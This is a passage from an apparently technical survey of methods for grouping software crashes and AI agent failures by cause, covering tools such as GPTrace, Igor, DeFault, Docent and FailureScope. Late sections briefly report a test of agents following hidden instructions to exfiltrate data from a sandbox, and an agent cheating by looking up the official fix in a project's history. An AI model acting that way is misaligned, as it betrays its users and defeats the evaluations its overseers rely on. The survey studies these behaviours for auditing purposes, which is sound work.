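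$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{\sum_{c \in M} e^{-m p_c}\, e^{-n d_c}}{\sum_{i=0}^{\max} e^{-m i}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the component's position, counted from 0 at the top, and $d_c$ measures how much the function names within it differ. The constants $m$ and $n$ come from past duplicates. If $m = 1$, a match at the top counts about seven times as much as a match two places lower.

K-Detector handled 97% of 203 recent failures as engineers would have. It correctly matched 157 to known bugs and treated 40 as new, but got 6 wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to traces that share irrelevant components near the top, where the formula gives the most weight. The 97% is a good result for a tool meant to save engineers work, but it measures agreement with their decisions, and nobody tested whether one repair stopped all the failures matched to a bug.

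*Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) introduced *dedupT*, which combines an embedding model trained to place traces from the same bug close together with a classifier that ranks the existing buckets for each new report. The task is difficult because traces from different bugs can be very similar. For example, two reports from the programming tool Eclipse have the same exception (the type of error), the same top function and 27 consecutive functions in common. People had filed them as different bugs, and only the calls just below the top distinguish them.

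Al Mamun and colleagues compared dedupT with TraceSim, an older method that aligns traces function by function, on 100 Eclipse reports. They used mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 for a report if it ranks the correct bucket first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages over all reports. dedupT scored 0.811 and TraceSim 0.672. dedupT ranked the correct bucket first for 75 reports, and TraceSim did so for 59. The correct bucket was missing from dedupT's top ten for 9 reports and from TraceSim's for 17.

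In 8 of dedupT's 9 complete misses, its top result had the same exception type as the new report, and in 6 it also had the same top function. These results looked like matches, but people had filed them as different bugs. For TraceSim, the exception type matched in only 10 of 17 misses. With so few misses this is only suggestive, but the errors that remain with a better similarity measure may be the ones that are hardest for a reader to spot.

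Much of dedupT's success depends on labelled examples. On reports from NetBeans, another programming tool, Al Mamun and colleagues also tried the smaller of OpenAI's two embedding models without any training on crashes. Ranking reports by the distances between embeddings scored 0.121 on 200 reports and never put the correct bucket first, though a rate of exactly zero may mean there was a fault in the set-up. Adding a classifier trained on labelled duplicates raised the score to 0.696 on the full test set, close to TraceSim's 0.700. Teams that group AI transcripts rarely have thousands of labelled duplicates to train on.

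### Where the labels come from

The labels for both K-Detector and dedupT come from people marking reports as duplicates. If people decide by comparing stack traces, a tool that compares stack traces will repeat their mistakes and be scored as correct. Suppose 100 pairs of crashes share a bug, but only 60 of the pairs look alike, and engineers link only those. A tool that finds 57 of the 60 appears to find 95% of duplicates but actually finds 57%. Also, if engineers have merged two bugs that look alike, a tool that merges them is scored as correct.

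This seems to matter in practice. SAP was already matching crashes by the edit distance between their traces when its engineers made the labels that Yang and colleagues used. In the dedupT study, the first author inspected the ranked buckets, looking only at the exception and the top ten functions, and accepted a bucket for 93 of the 100 reports. The official labels agreed with 89 of those 93 choices. We would expect such agreement if visible similarity is a good guide to causes, but also if the people who made the labels relied on the same evidence. Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the four disagreements may involve related failures that the labels kept apart.

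Missing labels are also a problem. In the Eclipse, NetBeans and Gnome collections, between 87% and 91% of buckets contain a single report, mostly because nobody marked it as a duplicate. The evaluation treats each of these reports as a separate bug, whereas Glerum and colleagues counted all lone reports as sorting errors. The collections differ in size and in how the reports arrived, so both assumptions could be partly right, but the choice between them makes a large difference to the score.

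Patches are better evidence than duplicate marks, but they exist only for repaired bugs. By November 2020, developers had patched 2,526 of the 3,736 kernel bugs that Syzbot's testing had found, so about a third were outside the study. If the hardest bugs to diagnose also stay open longest, the study's sample is easier to diagnose than the full set. Some crashes never reach a developer. Glerum and colleagues estimate that Windows XP users submitted only 40% to 50% of error reports.

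Even the crashes that do arrive may get no attention if their group is small. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ranks groups of crashes by size and lists the bugs that people have linked to each group. Wang, Khomh and Zou, in *Improving bug management using correlations in crash reports*, note that developers usually file bug reports for the largest groups, although one bug can produce several groups. At Microsoft, according to Shetty and colleagues, a group leads to a bug report only once it contains enough crashes. If one bug's crashes are spread over five groups, each group might therefore stay below the threshold, and nobody would look closely enough to discover that the groups have the same cause.

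## Tests of crash grouping against known bugs

The causes of many user-reported crashes remain unknown, so researchers who want a stricter test of crash grouping produce their own crashes with a fuzzer. A fuzzer generates random inputs, usually by altering existing files, runs a program on each input, and saves those that make it crash. Many fuzzers also record which code each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new code.

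Fuzzing allows a controlled test because the crashes all come from one version of one program, and the researcher has the exact input behind each of them. The researcher can therefore change the program, run the same inputs again and see which crashes stop. A fuzzer also often finds thousands of inputs that trigger the same bug, so there are many crashes to group.

### Where the cause labels come from

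Most of these tests take their labels from patches. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) explains that developers rarely write a fix that works for only one input. A limit on the length of some text, for example, works for every text that is too long. So if two inputs crash the old program but not the patched one, they share the bug that the patch repairs, provided it repairs only one. This test is counterfactual and doesn't depend on how alike the two crashes look.

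Another way to get labels is to plant the bugs. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) reinserted 118 previously fixed bugs into recent versions of seven widely used programs. Next to each bug they added a small check, called a canary, that records when the program reaches the faulty code and when the input meets the condition that triggers the bug. They wrote these conditions by hand from the patches and the developers' discussions, so the labels still involve some human judgement.

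One of their examples shows how one bug can be mistaken for another. A function copies a text into a space meant for 16 characters, then divides a number by the text's length. If the text is empty, the program divides by zero. If the text has exactly 16 characters, the copy runs one byte over the end and resets the stored length to zero, which again causes a division by zero. The two crashes happen on the same line with the same error. Repairing the copy would stop only the second crash, whereas checking for a zero length before the division would stop both. The second crash could therefore get either label, depending on which patch the researcher tried first. Magma handles such cases by ignoring every canary after the first one that triggers, so it treats the earliest fault as the cause.

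Experts can also label crashes by hand. In *DeFault*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a debugger to trace crashes back to the faulty code, wrote down the conditions that triggered each bug, and used scripts to check which crashing inputs met them. This can work for an unrepaired bug, but then there is no patched program to confirm the expert's labels.

### Nine bugs and 57,142 "unique" crashes

Klees and colleagues used patches to test the two grouping rules that were most common in fuzzing research. The first, the coverage profile, is built into the popular fuzzer AFL. It counts a crash as new if the program made a jump between two pieces of code that it had made in no earlier crash, or skipped a jump that it had made in every earlier crash. The second groups crashes by stack hash, a short code computed from the top few functions on the stack trace, so crashes with the same top functions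 are grouped together.

Klees and colleagues tested `cxxfilt`, a small tool that makes the function names in compiled programs readable. They fuzzed an old version with AFL and a variant called AFLFast, and got 57,142 crashing inputs that the coverage rule treated as distinct. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source files, and ran every input on every version.

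The labels could have been wrong for two reasons. First, an unrelated change can stop a crash, for instance by moving data so that a faulty read hits harmless memory. Klees and colleagues therefore compiled each version with error detectors and counted any error report as a crash. Second, a single change can repair several bugs, so they read every change that had stopped a crash and split one large import of code into five repairs.

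The final count was nine bugs. The table below omits about 100 inputs, either because they still crashed the newest version or because nobody could explain why a change had stopped the crash. The stack hashes use the top three functions on the stack.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes also found under another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
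| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The coverage rule overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashing was much more accurate but still overstated it by a factor of about 66, producing 595 hashes for nine bugs.

Stack hashing also merged different bugs. About 16% of the hashes occurred with more than one bug. This figure understates the problem, because bugs B and D account for most of the hashes and share few of them. For four of the nine bugs (A, E, F and G), most of the hashes also occurred with another bug. Bug G had no hash of its own, so a developer who kept one crash per hash could easily have discarded the only evidence of it. In five cases, a fuzzing run produced only one crash from a bug, and its hash matched another bug's.

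Changing the number of functions in the hash doesn't solve this. Klees and colleagues describe a program in which a faulty function, `format`, corrupts a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. A hash of the top three functions correctly groups the crashes that come through `f` with those that come through `g`. A hash of the top five includes `f` or `g`, so it separates them. A hash of the top two leaves out `format`, so it merges this bug with any other that corrupts text before `prepare`. The right number of functions depends on how far the crash is from the fault, which differs from bug to bug.

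Bad grouping exaggerated the advantage of one fuzzer, AFLFast, over another, AFL. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes, a highly significant difference (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but it found only slightly more actual bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed, seven relied on coverage profiles and seven on stack hashes. Their experiment covers only one program, and they leave open whether others would behave the same way, but the errors are so large that the exact ratios hardly matter.

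### Grouping crashes by the change that stops them

Patches make good labels, but they come too late for triage, because whoever wrote the patch has already diagnosed the bug. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) instead generates crude fixes automatically and groups crashes by the fix that stops them.

Their main example is a program that crashes because it tries to use an empty pointer (a variable that should hold a memory address but doesn't). The method works like this:

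1. Run one crashing input in a debugger and find the line where the program crashed.
2. Look for an empty pointer on that line, moving back through the code if there isn't one.
3. Insert a check just before the pointer's use, so that the program exits quietly if the pointer is empty.
4. Run the input again to confirm that the crash has stopped.
5. Run all the other crashing inputs on the changed program. Those that no longer crash join the first input's group.

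For overflows, where the program copies more data into a space than it can hold, the software shortens the copy to one byte. Writing and confirming a fix took 18 seconds on average.

The automatic fix doesn't have to be a good repair. One bug in SQLite, a database program, arose because the code ignored an error while processing a query. The developers' patch checked for that error. The automatic fix only checked for an empty pointer much later in the run, but it caught the same kind of crashing input.

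van Tonder and colleagues tested the method on 21 bugs in six programs. For each bug they started from one known crashing input and altered it, which gave them 5,181 crashing inputs in total. They then compared the groups from the crude fixes with those from real patches. The groups matched exactly for 19 bugs. The fixes for the other two missed seven crashes, because the program had failed at places that the inserted check didn't cover. By comparison, AFL's own grouping left 754 duplicate reports, and that of another fuzzer, Honggfuzz, left 1,037. Starting from known crashes probably inflates the number of duplicates, as van Tonder and colleagues acknowledge, so ordinary fuzzing would give the method less of an advantage.

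They also had to guard against fixes that stop too many crashes. Making the program exit immediately, for example, would prevent every crash and put all the bugs in one group. Defining "same cause" as "same fix" is therefore useful only if the fix is narrow. In the two test programs that contained several bugs each, no automatic fix for one bug stopped another bug's crashes. Even a narrow fix can fail to group an input that triggers two bugs, because the program still crashes when only one of them is fixed.

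The method's main limitation is that someone has to write a template for each type of bug. Eighteen of the 21 bugs involved null pointers, and the other three were overflows. When Zhang and colleagues later tried the method on a wider range of bugs, it produced many duplicate groups. They attributed this to its limited support for bug types.

### Changing the record before comparing it

Other methods still group by similarity but try to compare something closer to the cause. In *Igor*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note that fuzzers favor varied inputs, so two inputs that trigger the same bug may run a lot of unrelated code before reaching it. Their tool first tries to remove that code from the runs.

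Igor first shortens each crashing run with a fuzzer that works in reverse. The fuzzer repeatedly alters the crashing input, for 15 minutes by default, and keeps the versions that still crash the program while running less code. It then picks the simplest version that crashes at the original place. Igor builds the control-flow graph of the shortened run. Each point in the graph is a basic block, a stretch of instructions with no branches, and a link joins two points if the program went from one block to the other. A loop looks the same in this graph whether it ran twice or two thousand times. Finally, Igor measures how much local structure each pair of graphs shares and clusters the crashes, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score.

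Shortening reduces the part of the distance that comes from context. Igor changes the failed run itself and checks that the program still crashes, whereas a summary changes only the description of a failure. In the program `tiffcp`, crashes from four bugs formed nine mixed clusters before shortening and four correct ones afterwards. Jiang and colleagues also used patches to check whether any of the 5,535 final shortened inputs triggered a different bug from the original, and found none that did.

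Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeFault, takes a different approach and compares the crashes with normal runs. For each basic block $b$ it calculates the mutual information between the block and the outcome of the run, $y$ (crash or normal exit):

$$I(y; b) = H(y) - H(y \mid b)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and $H(y \mid b)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know how often the block ran. If half of all runs crash, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Knowing how often a block ran removes all of that uncertainty if the block runs in every crash and in no normal run, and none of it if the block runs equally often in both. DeFault picks the block that reduces the uncertainty most, groups all the crashes that ran it more than some threshold number of times, and repeats the process on the remaining crashes.

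DeFault discards code that every run shares, which similarity measures have trouble doing. In Zhang and colleagues' test of 22,216 crashes from 20 programs, it missed no bugs. It would probably still merge two bugs if reaching either one requires running a block that normal runs seldom reach, such as the code for a rare file format. It also split some bugs in which a program uses memory that it has already released, because normal runs often contained the same mistake without crashing, which made the faulty blocks poor predictors of a crash.

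### GPTrace

Herter and colleagues' tool, GPTrace, groups crashes using embeddings and density-based clustering, much as developers now group AI transcripts. Their evaluation of it is therefore the closest thing to a test of that procedure against many known bugs.

GPTrace first reruns each crashing input to collect a stack trace and a report from AddressSanitizer, an error detector that stops a program when it misuses memory and describes the error, such as a read beyond the end of a block. The tool then cleans both records. If the same function appears thousands of times in a row in the trace, it keeps one copy. It also makes a second, coarser version of the trace without the values passed to each function. It removes the map of nearby memory and the copy of the trace from the AddressSanitizer report.

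An OpenAI model turns each of the three texts into an embedding. GPTrace scales the embeddings to the same length and adds them up:

$$v_s = \sum_{d} \frac{v_{d,s}}{\lVert v_{d,s} \rVert}$$

where $v_{d,s}$ is the embedding of text $d$ for crash $s$. Adding them strengthens whatever the three texts have in common. The tool keeps only 64 of the 3,072 numbers per embedding, since clustering algorithms work badly with very long lists and the model packs the most important information into the first numbers.

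GPTrace then does the clustering with a version of HDBSCAN that has one extra setting, a distance below which it won't split clusters any further. The result depends heavily on this distance, and a developer has no labels to help choose it. GPTrace therefore tries many distances and narrows down the resulting groupings in three stages. It keeps up to ten whose density-based score is within 20% of the best, then keeps those whose clusters survive over a range of distances nearly as wide as the widest, and finally takes the one with the fewest clusters. This selection uses no labels. But Herter and colleagues say they adopted the second criterion because groupings that scored well on it had looked more like the true ones, so labels seem to have influenced the design.

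The GPTrace evaluation used about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs, and clustered each program's crashes separately. The researchers first had to rename all the input files, which were stored in folders named after the bugs. File names sometimes appear in stack traces, so the embedding model could have used the bug names to group the crashes.

The table compares GPTrace with three other methods. Crashwalk hashes the whole stack trace. Herter and colleagues got the DeFault result from their own version, which they wrote from the published description. They say the original code isn't public, although Zhang and colleagues give an address for it. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns are averages over the 14 programs.

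| Method | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure | F-measure without single-bug programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 98 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| Crashwalk | 98 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| DeFault (rewritten) | 82 | 97 | 82 | 74 |
| Igor | 78 | 83 | 72 | 68 |

GPTrace groups crashes clearly better than stack hashing does. Both rarely put crashes from different bugs in the same cluster, but GPTrace produced 75 clusters for the 50 bugs, while Crashwalk, the stack-hashing tool, produced 1,213. A developer could read one crash from each of 75 clusters in a reasonable time.

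The order of the other methods is less certain. Four of the 14 programs have only one bug, so a method can get a perfect score on them by putting all the crashes in one group. The last column averages the F-measures for the other ten programs. DeFault drops below Crashwalk in that column because much of its advantage came from the four single-bug programs.

Igor's row isn't comparable with the others at all. However a method splits up a set of crashes, purity can't fall below the share of the commonest bug. For one of the programs, `sox` with WAV files, DeFault put everything in a single cluster and had a purity of 95%, so 95% of those crashes came from one bug. Igor's purity for the same program is 60%, which is impossible on the same crashes. The same thing happens for three other programs. Igor must have been working on a different mix, probably the smaller and more varied sample that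 it selects for itself. (Herter and colleagues put its shortening phase at nearly 4,000 processor-hours, which at 15 minutes each is enough for about 16,000 crashes.)

Jiang and colleagues had also reported far better results for Igor. On the nine programs that both studies tested, its average purity was 96% in their experiment and 66% in Herter and colleagues'. The bug counts differ too, with four bugs in one study and seven in the other for `sox` with MP3 files. Given these discrepancies, it would be rash to conclude that embeddings of stack traces beat a comparison of whole runs.

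A tool can also return the right number of clusters but group the crashes wrongly. For `tiffcp`, GPTrace returned six clusters for six bugs, with a purity of 85% and an inverse purity of 99%. So 15% of the crashes were in a cluster where another bug was more common, but almost all were in the main cluster for their own bug. Both figures are possible only if at least one bug sits almost entirely inside a cluster that another bug dominates, while a small share of some bug's crashes makes up the sixth cluster. Herter and colleagues say that high purity lets a developer read one crash per cluster without missing a bug. That is true for most of their programs, but for `tiffcp` the developer would probably miss one.

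### When one cluster scores better than 22

The results were worst for `xmllint`, a program that checks XML documents. It has eight bugs in the test:

| Grouping | Clusters | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | 825 | 84% | 18% | 28% |
| GPTrace | 22 | 83% | 74% | 68% |
| Everything together | 1 | 79% | 100% | 74% |

The single cluster has a higher F-measure than GPTrace because one bug caused 79% of the crashes and so largely determines the weighted average. If all eight bugs counted equally, the single cluster would score about 16%. GPTrace could score higher or lower than that, because the published figures don't show how the smaller bugs are spread over the 22 clusters. GPTrace's purity is only four points above the minimum possible, so most crashes from the smaller bugs are in clusters where another bug is more common.

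Herter and colleagues call the 22 clusters acceptable for further analysis and the single cluster useless. I would say only that the 22 clusters give a developer more crashes to look at.

Crashes in `xmllint` are hard to group because they follow long paths through the code, and the paths often differ very little from one bug to the next. Even Crashwalk, which groups two crashes only if the hashes of their whole traces match, has a purity of just 84%. So about one crash in six had the same trace hash as a larger number of crashes from another bug. No method that uses only the information Crashwalk uses could have a purity above 84%.

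GPTrace's result was also fragile. It returned a single cluster when Herter and colleagues left out the memory reports, and again when they replaced OpenAI's embedding model with either of two others. A developer without labels would have no obvious way to tell which grouping was right. With the full set of records, the choice of clustering algorithm mattered for other programs too. For `sox` with WAV files, HDBSCAN put only 56% of crashes in their bug's main cluster, while k-means put 99% there using the same embeddings. But k-means split the crashes from the one bug in `exif` into 20 clusters.

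### Errors in the labels

Even patches and public bug records contain mistakes. Herter and colleagues used a collection of crashes from Jiang and colleagues that originally had 61 labels. They removed one label because all its inputs also appeared under two others, and they merged labels that Jiang and colleagues had found to share a cause, which left 54. They could not reproduce any of the crashes for four of these, so the final test had 50.

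Jiang and colleagues found that one public identifier covered two different bugs in `tiffcp`, because the program runs similar functions before both crashes. They also found that two identifiers for `sox` referred to the same bug, even though the crashes happened in different places. A developer confirmed that the two identifiers were duplicates.

A third case is a disagreement about what counts as one bug. FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, had six similarly named functions that all failed to check whether a piece of data was too short. The developers fixed five of them in one patch, then fixed the forgotten one ten days later in another. Someone later reported that the first patch was incomplete, and a third patch completed the fix. Counting one bug per patch gives three bugs, but Jiang and colleagues count only one, because the same missing check explains all three. Either count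 is reasonable, depending on what the labels are for.

Jiang and colleagues noticed this case because Igor had put crashes with all three labels in one cluster, and their scores use the merged label. The correction may well be right, but looking for label errors only where the clusters disagree with the labels will tend to raise the score. If a label and a cluster are wrong in the same way, nobody checks them. It would be fairer to review a random sample of labels without looking at the clusters, or to fix the labels before running the method.

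### From crashes to AI transcripts

GPTrace shows that embeddings and density-based clustering can group crashes by cause with high accuracy. Whether they can do the same for AI failures depends on how closely transcripts resemble crash records, and the two differ in some important ways.

The computer writes a stack trace at the moment of the crash, in a fixed format, and a function's name refers to the same code every time. The trace also often includes the fault. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of Firefox crashes in which 80% of the root causes were on the stack trace. An agent's transcript consists largely of text that the model wrote, including its own account of what it was doing. That text can describe one mistake in many ways, or give the same plausible explanation for different mistakes. The step that caused the failure may also be hundreds of steps before the end, and nothing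 in the format marks it.

Clustering one program's crashes at a time also made grouping easier for GPTrace, because differences between programs couldn't add to the distances between crashes. A developer could cluster each AI task's failures separately too, but might have only a handful per task instead of thousands.

Crashes also repeat. Herter and colleagues got a stack trace again from about 96% of their crashing inputs, so if a crash stops after a patch, the patch is very likely the reason. An AI agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. If an agent fails a task 60% of the time, one success after a developer changes its instructions is weak evidence that the change helped, because the agent would have succeeded 40% of the time anyway. Five successes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time if the change had no effect. One rerun is therefore often enough to test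 a fix for a crash, but testing a fix for an AI failure takes several, and the result is a change in the failure rate rather than a yes or no.

The biggest difference is that a code patch can change a single line and nothing else. Some causes of AI failures can be fixed in a similar way, such as a broken tool or a misleading sentence in the instructions. If the cause lies in the model, developers usually have to retrain it, which can change many behaviours at once. A very broad change, like the command to exit at the start of the program, can stop failures without showing that they share a cause. For example, an instruction to refuse every task would stop an agent from ever deleting the wrong file, even if the deletions had different causes. Anyone who uses fixes to label AI failures should therefore check that the agent still does its ordinary work after the change.

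Several of the methods could still be adapted. A developer could cut documents, tools and earlier steps out of a failed run for as long as the agent keeps failing, as Igor does with inputs, and then cluster the shortened runs. The developer could also compare failed runs with successful runs of the same task, as DeFault does, to find out which steps are specific to failure. Semantic crash bucketing would mean making one narrow change that prevents one failure, then rerunning the others to see which of them it also prevents. With 1,000 failures, 20 candidate changes and 10 reruns of each combination, this takes 200,000 agent runs. The developer could reduce that number by grouping failures by similarity first and rerunning a few from each group, including some from the edges, where a different cause is most likely.

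## How AI failures are grouped in practice, and what the checks measure

Researchers who group software crashes can often check their groups against patches. People who group AI failures seldom have cause labels, so they check properties that are easier to test, such as whether the clusters are compact, match known topics, make sense to readers or predict new failures. Clusters that mix several causes can pass all of these checks.

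### Tasks, actions and summaries

The simplest systems embed the text of each failed task and cluster the embeddings. *FailureScope* tried this as a baseline on 1,253 benchmark tasks. It left 45% of the tasks unclustered and grouped the rest into 15 clusters, only 6 of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. The task text also doesn't include the model's answer, so unrelated mistakes on similar questions get similar embeddings.

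Transcripts record what the model did, but much of their text is about the task. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that looks for misbehaviour by comparing the individual actions of agents. Raw actions can cluster by software project, so GPT-5.2 first summarises each action without the project-specific details. If two agents search for a function in different projects, the summaries of those actions should then be similar.

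In Clio, Anthropic's 2024 system for studying how people use its models, a language model summarised each conversation and software clustered the summaries. Anthropic checked Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics it already knew. This check suits a system for finding out what people talk about, but conversations on one topic can go wrong for many reasons.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, has the developer write a rubric, such as "cases of cheating" or "types of environment issues". A language model then searches the transcripts for matches, and Docent clusters the results. The rubric therefore limits which causes can appear. A developer who searches failed runs for environment problems will get clusters of environment problems, even if most of the runs failed because the agent misread the task.

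Transluce used to recommend search and clustering as the main way to use Docent, but now directs developers to a plugin. With the plugin, a coding agent writes an analysis plan and language models read the transcripts in stages. In Transluce's sample instructions, a judge model names the main failure modes in each transcript. The agent groups these into categories, then splits the categories into smaller ones that are still common enough to matter but specific enough for a developer to act on. This is close to grouping failures by what fixes them, except that the agent finishes grouping before anyone has tried a fix.

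Another Docent workflow comes closer to identifying causes. Transluce wanted to know why the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The workflow compares a failed run of the newer model with successful runs of the older one on the same task, and checks whether avoiding the failure helped the older model succeed. Using the same task rules out differences between tasks as an explanation. But the runs still differ in many other ways, and the workflow relies on a language model's judgment of which difference mattered.

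OpenAI's worked example of grouping agent failures uses 992 synthetic runs of a multi-agent system that handles car orders. Software turns each run into a short document that lists the type of order, the market conditions, the handoffs between agents, any problems graders found and how the run ended. It then clusters the documents from runs with signs of trouble and counts how often each type of order appears in each cluster. Some of the association between order type and cluster is built in, because the documents include the order type. OpenAI makes the general point that the document "defines what the clustering algorithm is allowed to notice".

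The example also ranks the events in a cluster's runs as suspects:

$$\text{suspect score} = 0.4\,\text{proximity} + 0.3\,\text{frequency} + 0.2\,\text{bridge} + 0.1\,\text{role}$$

Proximity is high for events close to the visible problem, and frequency is high for events that recur across the cluster. Bridge is high for events that connect parts of the run, and role is high for agents or tools with a plausible link to the problem. OpenAI warns that a high score doesn't prove causality. The formula doesn't compare failed runs with successful ones, so a routine handoff that happens in every run could rank near the top. To support the clusters, OpenAI points out that they match recognisable business problems, such as pricing drift. Since the orders are synthetic, a developer could run a much better test by planting known faults and checking which clusters the resulting failures fall into.

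### Descriptions of the error

*ProbeLLM* aims to find causes, defining a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with "a common error mechanism or underlying cause". GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error. An embedding model then encodes the question and the description together, and HDBSCAN clusters the embeddings.

For each cluster, the system then selects a few failures near the centre and a few at the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model reads these examples and describes the failure mode. The correct answers make it less likely to describe the weakness too broadly. Some pairs may come close to a controlled comparison, because the system creates many of its questions by changing a detail of an earlier one. But the pairs affect only the description, so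 they can't correct a cluster that mixes two causes.

One of the published clusters, on database design, may well group errors with different causes. The model stores authors' names in two places, so the copies can differ. It also writes validity rules that refer to other tables, which standard SQL forbids in that position. The cluster's description suggests that both errors come from imitating common templates without checking them. That may be right, but a reminder about the SQL rule would fix only the second error, so the cluster contains two problems if errors with the same cause must have the same fix.

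The researchers tested the clusters with an odd-one-out task. Five annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked the intruder 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Readers clearly find something in common within the clusters, but it could be the subject of the questions rather than the type of error. The embedding includes the question, so it may group failures by subject, and an annotator can spot a database question among arithmetic problems without understanding any of the errors. The researchers matched intruders for topic difficulty where they could, but drawing the intruder from the same subject would have been a stricter test.

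The annotators also rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples, but a description can be faithful to every example and still describe a symptom rather than a cause.

In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on failures that the system had found, mixed with questions that the models had answered correctly. Both models improved on error-prone questions and stayed about as good on general ones. The researchers could have tested causes more directly by training on half the failures in one cluster. If the other half had then disappeared while failures in other clusters remained, that would have been good evidence of a shared cause.

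### Which models fail on which task

*FailureScope* mostly ignores the text and compares tasks by which of 18 models failed them. It starts with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and keeps the 1,253 that at least one of four frontier models failed. Each task gets a text embedding and a list of 18 passes and failures. After scaling both to the same length, the method joins them with weights:

$$z = [\,0.1\,z_{\text{text}},\ 0.9\,z_{\text{failures}}\,]$$

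The squared distance between two tasks is then 0.01 times the squared distance between their texts plus 0.81 times the squared distance between their failure lists, so a difference in failures counts 81 times as much as the same difference in text. The method compresses these lists to 30 numbers, clusters them with HDBSCAN and splits the largest cluster. This produces the 25 clusters mentioned earlier, which have a silhouette of 0.119.

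Many clusters mix benchmarks. Questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, appear with short programming tasks from MBPP. (The paper reports that 86.7% of the clusters draw on at least two benchmarks. No whole number of 25 clusters gives this percentage, but 13 out of 15 does, and the paper mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters. The figure may be a leftover.)

A mixed cluster could reveal a shared weakness that comparing text would miss. For example, a model that handles exceptions to rules poorly might answer a law question incorrectly and write a program that fails on a special case. The two outputs would look quite different, but training the model to handle exceptions better might fix both failures.

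Tasks that the same models fail could also just be equally hard. If the 18 models had a strict order of ability and each solved every task up to its level, only 19 patterns of failure would be possible, one for each level of difficulty. Two tasks with the same pattern might then have only their difficulty in common. A pattern is better evidence of a specific weakness when a strong model fails tasks that weaker ones solve.

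For most of the tasks, the failure lists contain little information. All four frontier models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, so their results can't distinguish these tasks. Twelve of the other models have no results for three of the benchmarks, and 55.2% of all entries are missing. The method fills each gap with the model's average. If two tasks lack results for all twelve models and the other six models failed both, their failure lists are identical, so missing data could put a knowledge question and a programming task in the same cluster.

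The 836 universal failures also look suspicious, because 809 of them come from MBPP and MMLU. MBPP is mostly basic Python problems, yet all four frontier models failed 453 of its 500 tasks. On HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, the same models all failed only 4 of 164. MMLU questions have four options, so four models guessing at random would all be wrong on about 158 of 500 questions, but the frontier models were all wrong on 356. In one group of business questions, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%.

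The most likely explanation is scoring errors. Different kinds of automatic checker score the models' answers to MMLU and MBPP, so a cluster that mixes the two may result from two separate scoring errors rather than a weakness in the models.

The permutation test described earlier doesn't settle whether the data contains real groups. To save computation, it keeps the original cluster labels when it shuffles the results. Labels fitted to one dataset usually fit it better than they fit a shuffled version, even if the original contains no real groups. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty and the pattern of missing results, and either could explain why the real data scored higher.

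Compactness is no more informative in practice than in theory. Filling the gaps with zeros instead of averages raised the silhouette from 0.119 to 0.774 and reduced the number of clusters to 10. In a second experiment, on 363 conversations with five models, the silhouette was 0.92. Each conversation was recorded as five pass or fail results, which can form only 32 patterns, so many conversations had to share the same point. The largest cluster contained 162 conversations that every model failed.

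Prediction is a more useful check. The paper leaves out one model, rebuilds the clusters from the others, and predicts in which clusters the missing model will fail most tasks. Using the most similar model's results as the prediction gives an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. AUC is the probability that a cluster where the model fails most tasks ranks above one where it doesn't, and guessing would give 0.5. The clusters can therefore help a developer anticipate where a new model will score badly. But failures would also be predictable if the tasks in a cluster were equally difficult, or if the same faulty checker scored the new model.

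The only labels that resemble causes come from language models. GPT-5.4 assigned each cluster a failure type, and GPT-5.4-nano did the same for the earlier 15 clusters. Their labels differed on four of those clusters, each time over whether the failures came from missing knowledge or bad reasoning. A developer would need to fix these two problems differently.

The method did help expose a fault in a third experiment, which tested whether agents would follow hidden instructions to send data out of a sandbox. For one type of attack, a judge model marked 73% to 100% of runs as successful, although the sandbox recorded no network commands. The transcripts showed that the agents had described the malicious script without running it. The diagnosis depended more on having two independent records of each run than on the clustering, which covered only nine combinations of attack and model.

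### Transcripts of misbehaviour

Auditors who look for misbehaviour may not know in advance what it looks like. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the official fix, the model called it "a routine investigation step". Hodoscope therefore leaves that judgement to people and shows them how groups of runs differ. It places the summaries of actions on a two-dimensional map and calculates, for group $g$ at each point $p$,

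$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

Here $f_g(p)$ is the density of the group's actions around the point, and $K$ is the number of groups. A high value marks a kind of action that one model takes unusually often compared with the others, or that a model takes more on one set of tasks than on another.

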